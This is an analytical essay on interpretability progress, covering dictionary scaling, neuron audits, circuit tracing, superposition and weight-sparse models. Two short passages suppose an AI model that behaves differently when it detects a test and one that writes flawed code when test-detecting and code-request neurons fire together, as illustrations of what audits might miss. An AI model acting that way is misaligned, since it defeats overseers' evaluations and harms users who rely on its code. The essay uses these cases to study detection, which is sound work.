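A dictionary of 34 million features seems to cover most activations but only a small fraction of all features. Finding ten times as many features adds another 306 million but raises the share of activations covered by only 11 percentage points.

The gap is probably wider in practice. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that if each feature needs exactly one entry, an error that falls as *n*^(−α) implies that feature frequency falls as 1/rank^(1+α). Under that assumption, OpenAI's exponent for 32 active entries gives a frequency of 1/rank^1.16, so the 34 million most common features out of a billion would account for about 97.5 percent of activations. Including ten times as many features would add less than 2 percentage points.

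This matters for safety because dangerous behaviour, like the planted faults in the earlier example, may depend on features too rare to affect the average score. For example, a model could have learned to behave differently when it detects a test, and ordinary web text might almost never activate the relevant feature.

But many safety-relevant concepts are not rare. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and security flaws in code, although they caution that having such a feature doesn't mean a model will act on it. They also couldn't tell whether a concept's chance of getting a feature depends on how often it appears in the language model's training text or in the dictionary's, because the two were so similar. If it depends on the dictionary's, researchers could train the dictionary on text about the dangers they want to detect and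 find the relevant features much sooner. This would take few extra resources, but it would help only with dangers that someone had thought of.

### The part that stays unexplained

Since mid-2024, researchers seem to have put more effort into understanding and improving dictionaries than into enlarging them. In September 2025, Michaud and colleagues still described the largest dictionaries as having millions of entries. The more recent survey by Barez and colleagues covers many newer designs, including transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which learn features shared between layers. It still lists dead and duplicated entries among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

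The open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models let outside researchers examine what the dictionaries miss. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) took the difference between the original and rebuilt activations and tested how much of this error they could predict by multiplying the original activations by a fixed matrix. The prediction should work well if the error consists of ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet.

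About half of the error was linearly predictable, although the figure ranged from 15 to 72 percent across dictionaries. This part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains the missing features. In the middle layers studied, the rest of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew across several orders of magnitude, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. Larger dictionaries also made their biggest errors on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

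Engels and colleagues then trained new dictionaries on each part of the error separately. The one trained on the stubborn half left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its features were about 5 points less interpretable. The difference is modest but consistent with the scaling results. The stubborn half also reduced the model's performance about as much as its size would suggest.

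Engels and colleagues also tried to remove the stubborn part of the error. A better way of choosing the active entries reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely reduced the stubborn part. Using dictionary outputs from earlier parts of the network did more, explaining between 4 and 14 percent of the stubborn part. In some other layers, this part shrank as dictionaries grew. They conclude that dictionaries can still become "better, not just bigger", which seems a fair reading of their results.

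A different problem could arise even in the part that does shrink. Some features may form continuous shapes, called manifolds, instead of single directions. The days of the week, for example, might lie around a circle. A dictionary can represent the circle roughly with a few entries, or more precisely with dozens that each cover a small arc. Each extra entry reduces the error slightly, so training may keep adding entries for a circle that appears often instead of using them for rare concepts.

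Michaud and colleagues model training as allocating *N* dictionary entries among features to minimise the total error, weighted by how often each feature occurs. In their model, feature frequency falls as 1/rank^(1+α), and the error on a feature's manifold falls as *n*^(−β) when it receives *n* entries. If β is larger than α, the number of features found eventually grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, multiplying the number of entries by ten would multiply the number of features found by only about 5.4. In one of their simulations, one common manifold took up so many entries that a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

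Nobody knows whether real dictionaries have this problem. In the model, the total error falls with an exponent equal to the smaller of α and β, so we can't tell from OpenAI's scaling law which case applies. The estimate of 97.5 percent above assumed the favourable one. Michaud and colleagues also found that when the points in their artificial data varied in strength as well as direction, extra entries soon stopped helping and the dictionary didn't fill the manifold. If real features are like that, manifolds may cause little trouble.

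### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

The results so far depend on the assumption that a dictionary describes something the model learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by comparing trained and random Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a further control, they fed the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token.

To score a feature, Heap and colleagues had a language model use the feature's written description to judge which examples had the right tokens marked. In the largest model they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The noise control scored near chance, which shows that the test could produce low scores. In the January 2026 revision of their paper, they describe the common quality measures as useful but insufficient.

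Part of the problem may be that such scores are too lenient. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well, even though it also fits many phrases that don't activate the feature. They expect this kind of mistake to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

The random-network result is a strong objection to using label scores to track progress, but a much weaker objection to dictionaries themselves. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a growing variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few tokens. A better measure could therefore distinguish trained models from random ones. Loss recovery is also meaningful only for trained models, since random ones predict text very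 badly with or without a dictionary.

Earlier work had found a clearer difference. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the parameters of their one-layer model and got many features for single tokens, and others they couldn't interpret. The two findings are compatible, because Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in small models. They cite a chess study in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, though they think language may differ because its concepts are naturally sparse.

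Interventions provide further support. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. A feature that only reflected patterns in the input text would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. But they showed this for selected features, and nobody has checked millions of features this way.

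### Which growth model fits

The evidence on fidelity fits diminishing returns. In OpenAI's formula with 32 active entries, each tenfold increase in dictionary size closes about 31 percent of the remaining gap to the ceiling. If dictionaries grew tenfold every year, fidelity would follow a curve of almost the same shape as the earlier diminishing-returns example, which closed 28 percent a year.

Dictionaries are unlikely to grow that fast. Four tenfold increases from 16 million entries would raise the variance explained from about 70 to 78 percent and take roughly four million times as much computing. This long extrapolation is imprecise, and Gao and colleagues expect the trend in training data to break at some point. But the computing estimate would have to be far too high for this to be a worthwhile way to gain 8 points.

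Concept share has more room to grow. If every new entry captured a new concept, ten times as much computing would find about four times as many concepts, so returns would still diminish but much less sharply. Splitting, duplication and manifolds would all reduce that figure. This measure also shows no sign of a ceiling, partly because nobody knows the total number of concepts.

None of these results is a step change. OpenAI's training method produced fewer dead entries and a steeper fall in error than the older one, but the scaling law fitted to dictionaries trained with it still has a constant term. The best evidence for a breakthrough in this line of work would be a dictionary that explained well over 80 percent of the variance on the same GPT-4 activations with only 32 active entries per token, and whose features still passed a comparison with a random network.

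## Evidence from audits of neurons, circuits and weights

Feature dictionaries add their own errors to any account of a network. Studying the original neurons avoids this problem, but for years most researchers thought language models' neurons were too polysemantic to be worth describing one by one. The leading candidate for a breakthrough in interpretability is the claim that these researchers were wrong, and that weak tools made readable neurons look incoherent.

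### How OpenAI arrived at 1.7 percent

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and test a description of each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, in three steps:

- *Explain.* GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, together with its activation on each token, and writes a short description.
- *Simulate.* GPT-4 then sees only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
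- *Score.* The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description is no help.

Bills and colleagues highlighted over 1,000 neurons that scored at least 0.8, about 0.3 percent of the total. The figure of 1.7 percent uses a lower threshold. It counts the 5,203 neurons for which GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The share of variance is the square of the correlation, so that threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.7, while a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64 percent of the variance.

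Neither threshold separates neurons that have a meaning from those that don't. Suppose a neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other sea travel. The numbers below are invented.

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "the Titanic" | Predicted from "the Titanic and sea voyages" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| steamship | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| voyage | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| three unrelated words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
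| **Correlation with real activations** | | **0.65** | **0.98** |

The same neuron fails the lower threshold with the first description and easily passes the higher one with the second. A low score in 2023 could therefore mean that the neuron had no simple meaning, that GPT-4 described it badly, or that GPT-4 misapplied a good description. Because the audit measured what GPT-4 could do with these neurons, 1.7 percent is better read as a lower bound on the share that people could understand.

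### What Cammarata now claims

Nick Cammarata, who helped to popularise the idea of superposition, argues in his essay of 15 October 2026 that he and much of the field misread the evidence for it. His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a case of two unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape.

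The new description makes predictions that the old one didn't. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron, and that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that it still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. This claim is weaker than saying the neuron detects only V shapes, but it still makes the combination of cats and cars look much less arbitrary.

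Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One language neuron first responded to the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

He also blames InceptionV1's architecture for much of the original confusion. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After he retrained the model with newer architectural features but the same size and data, he judged 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He reports that versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable, and that neurons in the smaller ones covered coarser concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds. If networks mixed unrelated concepts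 because they ran out of neurons, we would expect the small versions to be much harder to interpret.

The figures for language models are preliminary. They include the 70 percent of 500 sampled GPT-2 XL neurons and the 90 percent of Qwen3-32B's neuron poles. Cammarata estimates that another 7 percent of the Qwen3-32B poles have two related functions and that he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

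The 70 percent figure counts neurons, while the 90 percent figure counts poles, the positive and negative directions in which a neuron can be active. GPT-2's activation function cuts negative values almost to zero, so each of its neurons effectively has one pole, while neurons in newer models can be strongly active in both directions. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, each pole has one main job in about 81 percent of neurons. That would put the newer model about 11 points ahead of GPT-2 XL instead of 20.

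### Sampling error is the small part of the uncertainty

With 500 neurons, the standard error of the 70 percent figure is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

The usual 95 percent interval is therefore about 66 to 74 percent. Sampling error can't explain the difference from 2023. If the true share were still 1.7 percent, a sample of 500 would contain eight or nine such neurons, and Cammarata counted about 350.

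The judge is a much larger source of uncertainty. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of the neurons that really have one main meaning, and wrongly accepts some fraction of the others. If the judge passes 70 percent of the sample, the true share would be:

| Share of other neurons wrongly accepted (illustration) | True share with one main meaning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 72% |
| 30% | 62% |
| 50% | 44% |

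A wrong acceptance rate of 50 percent is plausible because a judge who looks hard for what a cat, a car and a pool table have in common will often find something, whether or not the neuron uses it. A good check would be to mix real neurons with random combinations of neurons and ask a judge who doesn't know which is which whether each has "one main meaning". If the random combinations also tended to pass, the 70 percent figure would mean little.

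The 2023 test had the opposite bias, because it failed any neuron whose description was slightly too narrow. Switching from a test that tends to reject readable neurons to one that may accept unreadable ones would produce a large rise even if researchers understood neurons no better. Some of the rise is probably real, since AI models write much better descriptions than GPT-4 did in 2023, but we can't tell how much from these two figures. If researchers scored new descriptions of the same 500 neurons with the 2023 test, eight or nine passes would match the old rate, and more than about 17 would be hard to attribute to chance.

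### The dispute over "one main job"

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has made the most substantial objections. He considers the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose, and IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Other methods support his worry about the definition. *NeuronScope* splits each neuron's behaviour into small conditions and groups the similar ones. Before a refinement step, it found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. One neuron, for example, had separate groups for causal context and preposition use. Cammarata might count some of these groups as offshoots of one job, and the clustering method may split groups too finely. But a neuron can easily have one main job by his criterion and five meanings by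 another.

Cammarata accepts that the number depends on how far an auditor goes into weak activations. He writes that a stricter reading tends to add related meanings instead of making neurons illegible. Counting only strong activations, he finds that about 97 percent of neurons in small samples are not arbitrary mixtures. In his view, the exact percentage matters much less than why several things share a neuron.

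This reply is partly convincing. Cammarata has good examples for the claim that a neuron's meanings are related, so researchers don't need a second network to untangle them, but that is different from the claim that a neuron has a single meaning. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

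However, a relation between meanings is useful only if it helps someone predict what else activates the neuron. "Contains 'pr'" and "V shape" both do this. The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" mostly doesn't, because although it makes sense in hindsight, a researcher who knew only the first link could hardly have guessed the last. If any chain of associations counts as one job, it is hard to imagine a neuron that has more than one. The objection is therefore stronger against recursive generalization than against the reinterpretation of the cat and car neuron.

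Nanda also worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, a problem that would remain even if every label were correct. Hindustan Times reports his reasoning that a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a dangerous plan when it activates together with one for socks. Cammarata replies that researchers should map the whole network. He argues that a broad concept such as deception probably consists of many smaller mechanisms, which are hard to identify without examining them directly.

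Reactions from non-specialists ranged from talk of a historic breakthrough to complaints that the findings lacked peer review. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, is hopeful but warns that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding itself or about what it means.

### What the companion paper adds

On 10 November, Tigges and colleagues published technical measurements needed for some of these questions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some neurons process any given token. They traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped the neuron's activations by these roles.

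Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. But Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", a more careful position than the essay's title suggests. They use random directions as a baseline in this part of the work. That is the right kind of control, but it tests neurons' roles in one model, not the earlier estimate for GPT-2 XL.

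They also found that setting the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier example, that increase is equivalent to losing about 44 percent of the training compute. So ignoring weak activations is a reasonable way to simplify the model, but it leaves out some computation that affects performance.

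The tests of the written descriptions are the most similar to those of 2023. A judge model given only a neuron's description can distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is less impressive for neurons that rarely activate. If a neuron activates strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when it does and when it doesn't, only about 2 percent of the passages the judge flags would strongly activate the neuron.

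Simulation is a harder test of a neuron's description, and it gives stronger evidence than a label score because the result depends on how the neuron affects the model's output. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. But not all the damage was repairable, and the test excluded weak activations. AI agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions only summarised the examples they were based on.

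These results make the central claim more credible, but they aren't an independent replication, because Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors and all of them work at Goodfire. The closest outside support so far comes from research on the narrower question of whether neurons are a natural unit. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of dictionary features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many features of transcoders, the trained substitutes for a network's neuron layers, closely follow single neurons. Given a random token on which such a feature is active and a random token on which it isn't, the neuron's activation ranks the two correctly at least 97.7 percent of the time for the median feature. Researchers who trained large dictionaries may therefore have partly rediscovered neurons, although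 a neuron that matches a feature need not have a readable meaning.

### From single neurons to circuits

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried to trace a model's whole computation from prompt to answer. They trained transcoders whose features can read from one layer and write to any later one, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others on a given prompt. They removed the weak links to get a graph of the model's steps, which they tested by changing features and observing the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that these graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They caution that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

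That quarter is a loose estimate of trace share, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. The share for ordinary text could be much lower. Comparison with the neuron audits is still useful, since a readable unit is evidently much easier to find than a readable path through many units.

Cammarata's essay describes a circuit of neurons in Qwen3-32B, which correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When researchers remove 18 neurons that a graph had linked to the film, the model answers "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" falls to 24 percent. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves it at 91 percent. The experiment shows that the linked neurons matter, but not whether all 18 are necessary or whether others could serve the same function.

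Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined these questions in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, he selected 12 neurons of his own, rather than using Goodfire's 18, and tried all 4,096 possible subsets.

His first experiment shows how a group of neurons can pass the usual checks for the wrong reason. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The neurons seem to supply a constant signal that the model needs, with no detectable information about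 any particular city, though a researcher who relied on the first test might have called them "capital city" neurons.

The second experiment used riddles with an intermediate step, such as *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into 12 neurons during the full riddle. Across three models, the answer then began with the intermediate step in 26 of 32 cases, which never happened when the activations were copied into random neurons. Part of the change was disruption, because activations from an unrelated riddle also greatly weakened the right answer.

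Usually, few of the 12 neurons were necessary. For *The Lion King*, the smallest sufficient subsets had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some results. The groups also worked on rephrased versions of the riddle but had much weaker effects on other riddles. An explanation that names 18 neurons may therefore be only one of several correct explanations, and it may apply to only one question.

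### Neuron groups that recur across prompts

Researchers usually pick a behaviour first and then look for its circuit, which favours behaviours that are easy to name. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) started with the neurons and then looked for behaviours. For 10 million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced the next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the prediction's sensitivity to it. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, and split the resulting network into groups of at most 128 neurons, which they call communities.

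They then tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. The tests use KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A community explains a set of layers on a prompt if

- removing the community changes the prediction by at least 0.7,
- removing nearly all neurons in those layers also changes it by at least 0.7, and
- keeping the community while removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers changes it by at most 0.2.

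Suppose there are only two possible next words and the model gives the likelier one a 90 percent probability. A divergence of 0.7 corresponds to a fall in that probability to about 33 percent, and a divergence of 0.2 to a fall to about 62 percent. The last test therefore allows a noticeable change in the prediction.

The best example is a group of six neurons, one in each of six layers, that makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing all six produces a median divergence of 4.99. When only these six and four neurons that are nearly always important are kept, out of 86,016 in those layers, the divergence is 0.053. Removing any one of the six makes almost no difference, because the others compensate. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

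Communities explained at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the test prompts. A random baseline reached 3 percent, so a fair part of that figure could arise without meaningful grouping. When a single community had to explain at least 12 of the model's 32 layers, the share fell to 3.3 percent. In both cases, "explain" refers only to how the neurons in those layers contributed to the choice of one token.

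The kinds of behaviour explained matter as much as the total explained. Shilov and colleagues sorted the communities from one of their six settings by type. Common phrases accounted for 31 percent of the explained prompts, while retrieval and computation accounted for 2.9 percent. Retrieval and computation include arithmetic and copying, which are closest to what people usually mean by reasoning. No single setting explained more than 5.7 percent of all prompts, so communities for retrieval and computation covered less than 0.2 percent of them.

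Shilov and colleagues don't treat 10.3 percent as an upper limit. Their method looks only at the last position in a prompt, so it misses mechanisms that pass information between words. It also assigns each neuron to one group per setting, although a neuron could belong to several. Yavuz's first experiment suggests a bias in the other direction, because setting neurons to zero can make a constant signal look specific. Excluding the 17 neurons that mattered on more than a fifth of prompts should reduce this bias but may not remove it. Like the neuron audits, this work comes largely from Goodfire. Its fixed thresholds and held-out prompts still make it one of the better starting points for tracking progress, because anyone can repeat the test on the same model in 2028.

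### Taking the weights apart

Neurons might still be the wrong unit if the network's mechanisms are spread across several of them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) is part of a line of research that divides up the weights instead of the activations. This research aims to write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, so that together they reproduce the original network but only a few are needed for any one input.

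Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons. The first neuron computes 3*x* + *y* and the second computes *x* + 3*y*. We can split the weights into two components:

| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 2*x* + 2*y* | 2*x* + 2*y* |
| Component B | *x* − *y* | *y* − *x* |
| Sum | 3*x* + *y* | *x* + 3*y* |

Component A responds to the sum of the inputs *x* and *y*, and component B responds to their difference. When *x* and *y* are equal, B contributes nothing and A explains the whole layer. Each neuron is part of both components, so someone who describes the neurons one at a time could miss that the layer performs two separate computations.

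In principle this approach can cover attention as well as neurons, because attention also consists of tables of weights. Like dictionaries, it has the problem that there are many ways to make the split. The same layer is also the sum of (3*x*, 3*y*) and (*y*, *x*), and we can tell which version is more useful only from the inputs the network actually receives. A coverage figure based on weights would count components, so it would start a new series rather than extend the ones for neurons or prompts.

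### Why readable parts can leave the computation unread

Coverage is much lower for prompts than for neurons.

| What researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons whose description captures over half the variance (2023) | GPT-2 XL | 1.7% |
| Neurons with one main meaning (2026) | GPT-2 XL | about 70% |
| Neuron poles with one main job (2026) | Qwen3-32B | about 90% |
| Prompts whose graph gave satisfying insight (2025) | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |
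| Prompts with at least one layer explained by a small group (2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3% |
| Prompts with at least 12 layers explained by one small group (2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% |

The models and criteria differ too much for the gaps to be exact, but there are good reasons to expect a gap of this kind.

The simplest problem is that behaviour can depend on a combination of neurons. Suppose neuron A is 1 when the text looks like a safety test, neuron B is 1 when the user asks for code, and both have perfect labels. A later neuron computes ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1), which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. When this neuron is active, the model writes flawed code. The labels for A and B don't reveal this. Cammarata could fairly reply that a complete audit would include the later neuron, whose label would reveal the behaviour. That reply works if one neuron responds to the combination,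 but less well if dozens of neurons each change the output slightly, because none of them would then have a suspicious label. Checking combinations directly is also impractical, since GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

Neurons also pass their outputs through a narrower channel. In GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons add their outputs to a shared list of 1,600 numbers per token, which later layers read. A list of that size has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to each other, so the outputs of even perfectly clean neurons must overlap. Controlled tests of superposition are needed to determine whether this overlap causes much interference in trained networks.

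Small gaps in understanding individual neurons also add up across a group. If each neuron independently has a 90 percent chance of having one main function, the chance that all 18 neurons in a group do is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 percent. If each neuron only has to be understood, and 97 percent are, the chance for the whole group is about 58 percent. These figures are too pessimistic where neurons duplicate each other's functions, since an explanation can then hold even if a few neurons aren't understood. But duplication also makes it harder to use the explanation to control the model. Someone may correctly identify a group that produces a behaviour, remove it, and find that a second group they hadn't looked for still produces the behaviour.

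## Evidence from theory and controlled experiments

Duplicated and overlapping neurons make a network hard to trace, but a good theory might show how to sort them out. To raise coverage suddenly, a theory would have to explain which units a network computes with, how to find them without trying every combination, and how to reject a wrong explanation that fits the data. Researchers can test ideas about the units in small networks where they already know the answer. Mathematics sets some limits in advance on finding the units and checking explanations.

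### What the toy model proves

The case for superposition rests largely on the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to store more concepts than they had dimensions. A calculation with the earlier cat, chair and bread example shows why sharing can pay. Suppose each concept is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. A network could store two concepts at right angles and always guess the average for the third, which gives an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). Or it could use three arrows 120 degrees apart. That arrangement has no error when one concept is present, an error of 0.5 when two are, and an error of 3 when all three are. Its expected error is

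3*p*²(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p*³ × 3 = 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³

The two arrangements are equally good at *p* = 1/3. If each concept is present 1 percent of the time, sharing makes the error about 65 times smaller. If each is present half the time, sharing more than doubles the error.

In a large network, overlapping outputs need not cause much interference, provided few features are active at once. GPT-2 XL's neurons share a list of 1,600 numbers, in which two random directions typically overlap by only 1/√1,600, or 0.025. If 100 features with random directions are active at full strength, the other 99 add an error of about 0.25 to the reading of each one, compared with a signal of 1. With 1,000 active features, the error would be about 0.8, and the readings would be nearly useless.

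None of this shows that trained language models store their concepts this way. In the toy model, the researchers chose the concepts, controlled how rare they were, and trained the network only to reproduce them. In real text, some concepts tend to appear together, such as "Paris" and "France", so they would interfere often. Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its dimensions.

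### Why mixed neurons are not proof of superposition

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also arise without it. For example, two neurons might compute *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are concepts. Both neurons respond to both concepts, so they would count as polysemantic. But there are as many neurons as concepts, and a later layer can recover each concept exactly, since half the sum of the two activations is *a* and half the difference is *b*. The concepts lie at an angle to the neurons. A neuron can also look polysemantic because researchers have missed what its meanings have in common, or because of recursive generalization.

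Readable neurons don't refute superposition either, since their outputs can still overlap. Arora and colleagues found sparse neuron circuits, which weaken the case for training a dictionary but don't show how many features the network stores.

A better test is to change a network's capacity, as Cammarata did by retraining InceptionV1 at different sizes, and see whether the mixing changes.

### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

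*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) describes an experiment in removing neurons. The researchers first built a language model with readable neurons, so that they would know what went into the compressed version. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute on any token, which pushes each neuron to specialise.

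To check that this had worked, they asked a language model to describe 100 sampled neurons and then use each description to sort unseen passages into those that activate the neuron and those that don't. It was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. They also looked for the circuits behind predictions on 15 prompts. In 14 cases, 50 or fewer neurons preserved 95 percent of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12.

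They then trained an ordinary dense layer of 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the readable model's middle layer. It reproduced about 92 percent of the variance in that layer's output. They also measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the total. Conversely, each dense neuron drew 80 percent of its total from about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which promote quite different next words, such as parts of the body after "own" and expressions of time after "upon".

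The figure of 150 is less informative than it looks. If 8,192 sparse neurons are each spread across 20 of 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron carries 160 of them on average, whatever the network has learned. The figure of 20 is more informative, because a layer that spread each meaning evenly would need about 820 neurons to reach 80 percent. Both figures probably exaggerate the mixing. Several sparse neurons are active at once, so a dense neuron that copied just one of them would also seem to draw on the others that are usually active with it.

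The same problem affects another result. Sparse neurons that are often active together shared more dense neurons, whereas the toy calculation suggests that a network should keep such concepts apart. But under this measure, neurons that are active on the same text will appear to share dense neurons whether or not they do, so the result is only weak evidence against the toy model.

The weights provide a second kind of evidence. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the sparse neurons behind each dense neuron and compared this average with the dense neuron's own weights. The typical similarity was 0.60, where 1 means the same direction, versus 0.15 after shuffling. We would expect this if compression had superimposed the sparse neurons.

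The experiment shows that superposition can arise in an orderly way in a network that processes natural language. It doesn't show that ordinary language models are compressed versions of wider, cleaner ones, because the researchers required the small layer to imitate a wide one. One control is also evidence against the simplest account of crowding. An ordinary model with all 8,192 neurons per layer, and no limit on how many could be active, scored only 67 percent on the description test. Its neurons were much less readable than those of the equally wide model with a limit on activity, so the limit made most of the difference.

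That control is some evidence against Cammarata's view that ordinary neurons are already clean, but it doesn't test the view directly. His estimates concern large models and mostly strong activations, while the test passages here included weaker ones. The describer was also a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The example neuron doesn't look like a chain of related meanings, but the researchers chose this one example to illustrate mixing. Training imitation layers of several widths would be a more decisive test, especially if auditors scored the neurons without knowing their layer's width.

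### Training networks to be readable

Training can make a network readable by limiting its activity or its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations.

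Researchers gave sparse language models, in which most weights are zero, 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many components as possible at their average activation while keeping performance above a target. The remaining components formed circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention unit copies the type to the end of the text.

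A second circuit gives better evidence that the method finds real mechanisms. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

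Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size reduced capability. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and readability, but Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider training frontier models this way infeasible. On more complex tasks, some concepts were spread over several components that also had other functions.

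A February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The circuits were clearly smaller on two pronoun tasks. On a question-mark task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks.

Small circuits for chosen tasks don't show how much of the whole network is readable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe single weights across all kinds of text. An AI model wrote a rule for when a weight matters, and the rule could apply to at most half of the positions in the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else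 could undo at most 25 percent.

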